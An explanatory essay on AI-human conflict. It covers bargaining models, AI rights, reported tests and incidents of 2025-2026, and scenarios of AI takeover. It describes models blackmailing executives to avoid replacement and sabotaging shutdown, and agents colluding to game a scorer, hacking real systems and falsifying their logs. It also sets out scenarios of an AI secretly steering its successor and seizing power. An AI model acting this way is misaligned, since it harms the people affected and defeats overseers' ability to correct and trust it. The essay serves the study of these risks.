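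This is wasteful, because humans and the AI would both do better if the AI took nothing now and kept a promise to take only 60 later. Humans would get 140 instead of 130, and the AI would get 60 instead of the 50 it could expect from an immediate war. But in the second period the AI could expect 80 from fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 60. Humans can foresee this and don't believe the promise, so the AI is worse off because it can't commit itself. It also has a reason to hide how fast it is improving, which would make the problem of disagreement worse.

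The size of the change matters. With the same costs, humans would lose nothing by waiting if the AI's chance rose only to 80%, since they could get 100 now and 30 later. Goldstein reports a similar finding from Fearon, that rational rivals may be able to bargain through gradual shifts in power, so he worries most about sudden jumps in AI capabilities. His historical cases include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and, more contentiously, Germany's fear of a stronger Russia in 1914. One of his remedies is to cap the growth of AI capabilities, and in the example a cap that held the AI's later chance to 80% would be enough.

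Some bargains would shift the balance of power between humans and AI. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI, leaving it less able to defend the rest of the deal. If it won permission to improve itself, it would become stronger and could ask for more later. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power to the AI.

He also argues that a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes stop at a coastline or spare each other's civilians, partly because each side has something similar to lose. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be in human cities. He suggests creating such boundaries, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. This might help contain a war, but it would also give AIs a base for fighting one.

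### The case for giving AIs rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes the conflict worse. An AI is its owner's property, so a company may delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's, and police and courts would side with the company if the AI resisted. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

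| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of nothing) or doesn't (5,000 instead of 3,000). This depends only on the order of the payoffs. The bargaining model roughly reduces to this game when neither side can make a binding deal.

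The bleak result depends on each side gaining a large advantage by attacking an unprepared rival. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a less bleak game in which either peace or war can be stable, depending on what each side expects. In that model, war becomes the only stable result once the AI has nothing to lose by confronting people. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

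Threatening an AI with punishment wouldn't help, they argue, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing left to lose. The obvious alternative is to give it a right not to be deleted. In their model, when humans exploit an obedient AI that has this right, the AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing and humans get 3,500. The AI therefore prefers obeying to a mutual war, which is worth 1,000 to it.

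But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone, so no version of the right would work. The right would also reduce humans' own share, which gives an AI good reason to doubt that they would honour it for long.

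Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them, as companies can, so that AIs and humans can create new value by trading. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful surprise attack.

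That calculation gives a gain in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only of patient traders. If each exchange counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only $3/0.01=300$. The total can pass 5,000 only if the discount per exchange is below 0.06%. That allows a discount of about 20% a year if there is one exchange a day, which doesn't seem very demanding, but less than 1% a year if there is one a month. Any risk that trade will end, perhaps because a new government repeals the rights, reduces the value of future gains in the same way as impatience.

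Trade also helps with the problem of growing power. In the two-period example, suppose that peace brings each side an extra 5 in each period and that war would destroy these gains. Humans could now get 105 in the first period. In the second, the AI would still require 80 of the 110 available, leaving humans 30. Humans would get 135 in total by waiting and 130 by fighting, so a modest amount of trade removes their reason to attack.

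Evidence from human conflicts that trade promotes peace is encouraging but mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review from 1999 found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. Yet Germany and Russia went to war in 1914 even though Germany was Russia's largest trading partner. Goldstein uses that war to illustrate the danger of a rising power. To prevent war, the gains from trade have to be large compared with what a side fears losing later.

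Developers could try something narrower without waiting for new laws. A company might promise an AI computing time, or to keep its weights, in return for useful work or for disclosing that it is misaligned. In the bargaining model, such a promise is worth making whenever keeping it would leave the company better off than the conflict it avoids. But Salib and Goldstein point out that under present law an owner can break a promise to its AI whenever it likes. The company could perhaps instead make the promise to a human trustee, who could sue on the AI's behalf.

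### Whether an AI has interests to bargain over

Rights and payments can influence an AI only if it has something to gain. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that plan strategically to achieve goals that conflict with ours, and they write that current systems are only beginning to pursue goals over time. A promise of computing power next year gives a system no reason to behave well today unless it has a goal that lasts until then.

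It is also unclear who would be party to the contract. A company may run thousands of copies of a model and then retrain or replace it within months. If a retrained model has different goals, paying it may do nothing to advance the goal the original model bargained for. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AIs, though they suggest that copies with identical goals might act as one party if they could coordinate.

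Developers also have to decide what to offer. They would hardly need to bargain if they knew exactly what an AI wanted and could change its wants at will. Without knowing what it wants, they may offer the wrong thing, and the AI's own account of its wishes may be unreliable. Offering money or computing power partly avoids this problem because the AI can spend them on whatever it wants, but that flexibility also makes them dangerous to give away.

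### Whether rights would speed the loss of human power

An AI that can own property can become rich and could spend its money on weapons, political influence or research that makes it more capable. To limit this risk, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private, and would make other rights conditional on not building up the means to harm people. They also argue that rights make little difference to very weak AIs, which people can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which could win without much risk. Between those extremes, they expect the gains from trade to outweigh the danger.

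This defence mainly addresses the risk of an attack, but people can lose power without one. Once the AI has a 90% chance of victory, the deals that both sides prefer to war give it between 80 and 100 of the 100 available. The model predicts peace in that case, but humans keep at most a fifth of the total. Property rights could help the AI reach that position sooner by funding its growth, even if it never broke a contract. They would also protect people much less if people ran out of things that AIs wanted to buy.

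### Whether either side would keep its word

Salib and Goldstein accept that courts can't enforce an AI's promise not to overthrow the government, because a successful revolt may leave no court to enforce it. They therefore rely on many small contracts instead of one large treaty. Courts can enforce a small contract, such as one for a vaccine, if the AI owns property that a court can take away.

Humans would have trouble making believable promises too. One legislature can repeal rights that another has granted, or tax an AI's earnings until the right to them means little. Salib and Goldstein reply that governments seldom do this to foreign companies, because it would destroy the gains from trading with them. But AI companies would lose valuable property under a law granting AIs these rights. They also have less reason than the public to want such a law, because a company that deletes a misaligned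 AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the danger that the AI will fight back.

Even if trade is worth more than conquest, each side will keep trading only if it expects the other to do the same. Suppose peaceful trade is worth a total of 6,000 to each side, with the other payoffs as in the table. A side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing, so it does better to attack first if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 50%. If trade is worth only 5,100, attacking first is better once that chance exceeds about 9%.

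## What AI agents did in tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026

An AI could have reasons to turn on its makers without acting on those reasons. In 2025 researchers reported that AI agents had blackmailed fictional executives or sabotaged shutdown commands in tests, and in 2026 agents broke into the computers of real organisations. Whether these were early revolts depends on what the agents were trying to do.

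Investigators can't easily establish why an AI agent acted as it did. They rely heavily on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. When they report that an agent believed or wanted something, they usually mean that it wrote something to that effect, but this text doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published simulations in which 16 models from several developers each managed a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the model read that an executive planned to replace it later that day and that he was having an affair. Anthropic didn't tell any model to threaten him, but it wrote the story so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid replacement. Colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and nobody could reach the board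 in time.

The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal, usually to serve American interests, and whether the company planned to replace the model. In another story, the model could leak confidential blueprints to a supposed rival company that shared its goal. The model had information that nobody would shut it down or restrict it, so self-preservation would not explain a leak. These are the results for six of the models, with 100 runs per figure.

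| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |

With neither a conflict nor a threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked documents once in 100 runs.

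GPT-4.1 behaved much as the instrumental argument predicts. It usually blackmailed the executive when replacement would have thwarted its goal, and hardly ever when it had no goal to protect. Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain, because it blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs even though it had no assigned goal and, according to the emails, its successor would have the same priorities. An agent that cared only about results should have accepted such a successor. Some models distrusted the emails, some reasoned that they had served the company well and so their removal must be a mistake, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive.

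The wording of a model's goals and instructions strongly affected its behaviour. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal concerned individual autonomy, but in only 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Anthropic also tried adding instructions not to endanger people, exploit private affairs or disclose confidential information. When Claude Opus 4 faced both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, these instructions cut blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaks from 96% to 75%, but the model still often disobeyed them.

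The high rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this at work. Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten the story to make Claude models more likely to misbehave, and it put the important facts close together. A model may have used the affair because stories rarely mention one without a reason. Models broke the rules far less often in the office tasks of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, which could often be done honestly. Anthropic's most extreme version, in which a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, was even more artificial. Most of the models it tested cancelled the alert at least some of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs.

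Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before acting. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real 107 times and blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those runs. It wrote that it was in a test 324 times and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those runs. This counts against the idea that the models were only playing a part in a story, because they should then have behaved worse when they recognised it as one. It also suggests that tests may understate the problem. But the model's beliefs were not assigned at random, so whatever inclined it towards blackmail in a given run may also have inclined it to write that the situation was real.

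At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use.

### Interference with shutdown

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested shutdown more directly. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task, even when explicitly told not to interfere with it. In some cases they did so in up to 97% of runs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a peer-reviewed account of Palisade's work, covers more than 100,000 trials and reports large differences between the 13 models tested.

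Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports the criticism that shutdown tests give models conflicting instructions, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers read the model's reasoning and concluded that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it that complying with shutdown came first, it stopped resisting.

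According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade responded to its critics by telling models that they must allow shutdown and that this took priority over any other instruction. Resistance mostly fell but didn't disappear. Ambiguity seems to account for all of Gemini's behaviour in this test but only part of some other models'.

*Incomplete Tasks* also reports that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came with the user's request. This surprised the researchers. A settled wish to survive shouldn't depend on where an instruction appears, so the result looks more like a flaw in how models learn to rank instructions. A model with that flaw would still be hard to switch off.

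### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to internal systems and private data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations study AI risk.

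ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the specified way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, which would have earned them full marks. They didn't submit those answers because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, but the agents put most of their effort over the following days into getting past one.

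The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Tricking the scorer is slightly closer to revolt than stealing answers would be, because developers rely partly on test scores to learn what a model can do, but the agents were still trying to pass the test.

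The agents' behaviour is hard to explain as confusion. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

The agents also cooperated to an extent that recalls Čapek's robots. One coordinated hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not do. But the sacrifice was often small, because recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and told at least one that it would fail anyway. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may therefore have been following a habit from training rather than pursuing a common cause, but the investigators had no mandate to find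 out.

Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined showed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small and obvious tests. When agents explained why, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the most severe exceptions was an agent that proposed a malicious code change under a misleading description. It is reassuring that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, but a record falsified to fool a scorer will also mislead any person who reads it.

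The investigation had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. They couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

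OpenAI judged the Hugging Face breach as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The same behaviour had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

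### Intrusions that other testers found

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to find hidden data and told them that the network was simulated and had no internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm.

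The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs but continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real, but then reasoned that it was not. It published the software, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

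Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That description is fair for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that models that kept going after recognising a real system did so because they thought it was part of the exercise, but it describes such reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. Anthropic was also judging its own product, although it was discussing an independent review with METR.

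Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say in how many runs a model could reach a real system, so this rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack one when it can.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in a smaller test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The actions were not all independent decisions, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused what it had left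 behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. A second tester reported further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

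AISI concludes that the agents did these things to complete their task. Mistakes in some prompts had led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI couldn't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and calls the evidence so far mixed.

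### Revolt, excessive zeal or bad testing

There are three ways to read these events. They may be early revolts, small only because present agents are weak. The agents may instead have pursued their assigned tasks too hard, breaking rules that got in the way. Or the testers may be at fault, because they told models to hack, removed safeguards and left real systems within reach. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, holds this third view, arguing that the system did what people directed it to do.

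Thierer's argument fits Anthropic's incidents better than the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic told its models to find the data and set no limits on where they could look. OpenAI allowed its agents to use only the specified weakness and warned them that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length while working to get around it. AISI's case falls in between. It hadn't forbidden its agents to deceive people online, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to.

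Bad testing and excessive zeal may also both be to blame. An open connection explains how an agent could reach a real company, and zeal could explain why it attacked one. Zeal alone can still be dangerous, since Omohundro's chess-playing robot resists its makers only because it is so intent on its task. An agent is rebellious rather than overzealous if it works against its overseers when its task gives it no reason to.

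One way to tell rebellion from zeal for the task is to see what an agent does with access that no longer helps with its task. A rebel would keep the access, hide it and perhaps copy itself somewhere safe. Anthropic saw no model try to copy itself out in its incidents, and AISI saw no agent try to break out of its test environment. At Hugging Face, the agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seems to have lost interest in the company's systems once they turned out to have no connection to its target. When Hugging Face later shut out the remaining agents, some decided to wait, and one told the others that its credentials had stopped working. All of this looks more like zeal than rebellion, but the evidence is incomplete. Many of the agents, including the leading ones, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended them, so nobody knows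 what they would have done after beating the scorer.

Whom an agent deceives also helps show whether it is in revolt, because a rebelling agent has most reason to deceive the people who can correct it. The agents at OpenAI mostly tried to deceive a scorer, and AISI's agent lied to a stranger who was an obstacle to its goal. An agent that falsified its records to hide its actions from its developers, when no score depended on it, would be much stronger evidence of revolt.

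Bad testing only partly explains the agents' behaviour. Anthropic's research model stopped once it understood that its target was real and off limits, but Opus 4.7 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not. Better test environments would have prevented the damage, but would not have removed these agents' tendency to continue when they know a target is real and off limits.

The most direct test would be a clear order to stop, because the agent would have to choose between its task and its overseer's authority. The shutdown experiments come closest to this, and their results varied by model. The summer's incidents add little evidence. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its first alert, but an agent that gets no warning of a shutdown cannot resist it.

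Experimenters could better separate these interpretations by rerunning the same model with one condition changed at a time, either making the task solvable, setting an explicit limit on targets, or removing the score. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate serious incidents in a roughly similar way, asking what motives drove an agent and how training produced them. Doing this for the Hugging Face breach would require the internal model behind most of the attack, but OpenAI told the investigators that the model was no longer available even to its own researchers.

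## How control could pass from humans to AI

To take and keep power, an AI with a motive to rule would need much more than the hacking skill that agents showed at Hugging Face.

### What a takeover requires

The most obvious requirement is ability, which matters only in comparison with the ability of whoever is defending. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the comparison as a gap between what AI systems can bring about, $C_{\text{AI}}$, and the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them:

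$$G(t)=C_{\text{AI}}(t)-C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap, but the formula is a useful reminder that better defences count as much as weaker AI. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The defenders will also have their own AI, and a system that could outwit any unaided human might not outwit people working with slightly weaker systems.

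An AI also needs some way of affecting the physical world. The same model poses different risks in an isolated test environment and in a company where it can send messages and place orders. Even an AI that only produces text can have some effect if people act on its advice, but only as long as they keep doing so.

Any AI relies on people to mine metals, repair power lines and run chip factories, a dependence Butler noticed in the machines of 1863. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* places the danger at the point where AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people. AI would need to reach that point mainly if it were to exterminate people. Dictators have ruled people whose work they needed, and an AI could in principle do the same, though those people could strike.

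Finally, the AI needs time before people respond. It can get this by moving fast, by hiding, or by doing things that nobody thinks worth resisting. The larger its lead in ability, the less time it needs. A slow takeover can succeed with a smaller lead if people don't recognise what is happening. The change is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of reversing it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

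### Sudden seizure after a rapid gain in ability

The best-known story of this kind is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed up work on their own successors. By September 2027 the company is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4. Each is a better AI researcher than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, so the copies supply the labour of about 15 million researchers. Progress in algorithms speeds up only about 50-fold, because limited computing power restricts the experiments they can run. The common objection that research has bottlenecks therefore works only if the real ones are tighter than the severe one already in the scenario.

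Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. Researchers find inconclusive signs that it is thinking about deception and takeover. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to much of the American government. Agent-5 could attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps gaining trust and responsibility. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* summarises this "race" ending, in which AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

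The AI gains ability suddenly, but the transfer of power takes more than two years, and people agree to most of it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues note that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Much therefore depends on the committee's vote. In the alternative "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in charge.

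The vote in turn depends on how close the rivals are. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of the next, whereas AI 2027 had assumed a lead of three to nine months. A follow-up from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each a month behind. A closer race makes it harder for any one company to stop. It also leaves no single AI far ahead of the others, which should make a quick seizure of control harder unless the AIs cooperate.

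The February grading found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but AI was speeding up research less than predicted. At that pace, coding would be fully automated in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

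The group's forecasts have since moved later and then earlier again. Its members had thought 2027 rather early even when they published the scenario, and around the turn of 2026 they expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported small changes in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. Their methods gave dates from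 February 2027 to mid-2028.

The main reason was a METR report of 5 November on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, the figure you get if the factors multiply ($2^{0.8}\approx1.74$). That would put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

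Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis matters because a forecast of runaway progress depends mostly on whether such bottlenecks exist. He also accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

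Another objection concerns the measurements. METR bases its estimate on scores in well-specified tests, and the writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests favour well-defined problems that a computer can mark. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies, where AI handles much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. Both could also be right if AI is greatly speeding up well-defined research tasks while messier ones lag behind.

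Experts don't agree on a date either. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Speaking for himself, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones describes the prediction of an overthrow that soon as an outlier, even among people who worry about AI takeover.

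All of this evidence is about ability. If METR is right, AI may become more capable than human defenders sooner than most people expected, but faster research at Anthropic doesn't give an AI control of factories or end its dependence on the people who run power stations.

### Takeover with human help

An AI without an army might win the support of people who have one. In AI 2027, American intelligence agencies worry mostly that a rogue AI would escape and offer to work for a foreign adversary in return for protection. The AI Futures Project has also published a piece on how the head of an AI company could quietly take over the world. A human would hold power at first in that case, and control would pass to AI only if the new ruler later came to depend on the system and could no longer correct it.

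Rival factions might accept an AI's help even if they expected to regret it. If one side in a civil war thinks the other is about to accept, it may lose the war by refusing, while the danger from the AI would come later, if at all.

Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* drew on historical conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he held the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Kokotajlo argued that modest advantages in technology and experience, together with skill at exploiting local quarrels, let small groups defeat large states. An AI might therefore not need overwhelming superiority to take control from humans.

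One objection is that smallpox explains much of the Spanish success. It killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population in 1520, and an epidemic may well have set off the Inca civil war from which Atahualpa had just emerged. Kokotajlo answered with the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz in the early sixteenth century without help from disease. But these were ports, and the Portuguese could dominate trade routes from them but never came close to ruling the large states inland.

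The historian Matthew Restall raises a more basic difficulty in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). The story of a few exceptional men comes largely from the conquistadors, who wrote to the Spanish crown hoping for rewards. Indigenous allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, vastly outnumbered the Spaniards at the siege of the Aztec capital. The conquest also took much longer than the familiar dates suggest, and an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

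If Restall is right, the analogy supports the idea that AI could take over with human help, but gives little support to the idea that a small group can win through better technology. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had good reason to think they were using Cortés to win their own war. They did defeat the Aztecs, but Spain ended up ruling the country.

An AI's situation would still differ from that of Cortés in important ways. Cortés could receive ships and men from across an ocean that his enemies couldn't cross, while an AI would run on hardware in territory that people control. People can also at least try to test an AI before trusting it and to have a second AI monitor it, and the Tlaxcalans had no way to do either with Cortés. But an AI could know far more about its hosts than Cortés, who relied on interpreters, and copies of it could advise several factions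 at once.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe how AI could take over without any plot, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because it has held throughout history, but AI could end it.

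In an invented example, a government raises 100 a year, 90 from taxes on people's work and 10 from taxes on machines. A general strike would cost it 90% of its income, so it has good reason to listen to the strikers. If automation then raises the revenue from machines to 490, while wages shrink until taxes on work bring in only 10, the government is five times as rich and the same strike would cost it 2% of its income.

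A government's reasons for spending money on people change too. If schooling a child costs 10 and later yields 15 in extra tax, even a selfish government will build schools. If AI drives wages down until the extra tax falls to 3, the government loses 7 on every pupil. It may still pay for the schools out of kindness or because voters insist. Rulers have also needed people's consent because they relied on soldiers and police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that check.

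Firms come under the same pressure from competition. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better and more cheaply will lose business to one that doesn't, even if its managers would prefer to keep them. As wages fall, households have less to spend, so firms produce more for governments, other firms and the owners of machines. This can happen without anyone intending it. Each decision to hand something over to AI may be reasonable, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and people could keep their formal authority after losing any effective influence.

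Kulveit and his co-authors think the usual remedies would weaken at the same time. People who lose economic power normally turn to the state, and people whom the state ignores turn to the press or take their money elsewhere. But rich firms can lobby the state, and AI may produce much of the news and culture that people would use to organise.

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, because they also get their income without needing much from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the economic need that may have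 helped to create them, though Norway still taxes its people and depends on their work.

Pensioners are another hard case for the theory. They do little paid work, yet democracies treat many of them quite generously because they vote and because most voters expect to grow old. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that a government respects elections partly because citizens could bring the country to a halt if it didn't, as they have been able to in every democracy so far.

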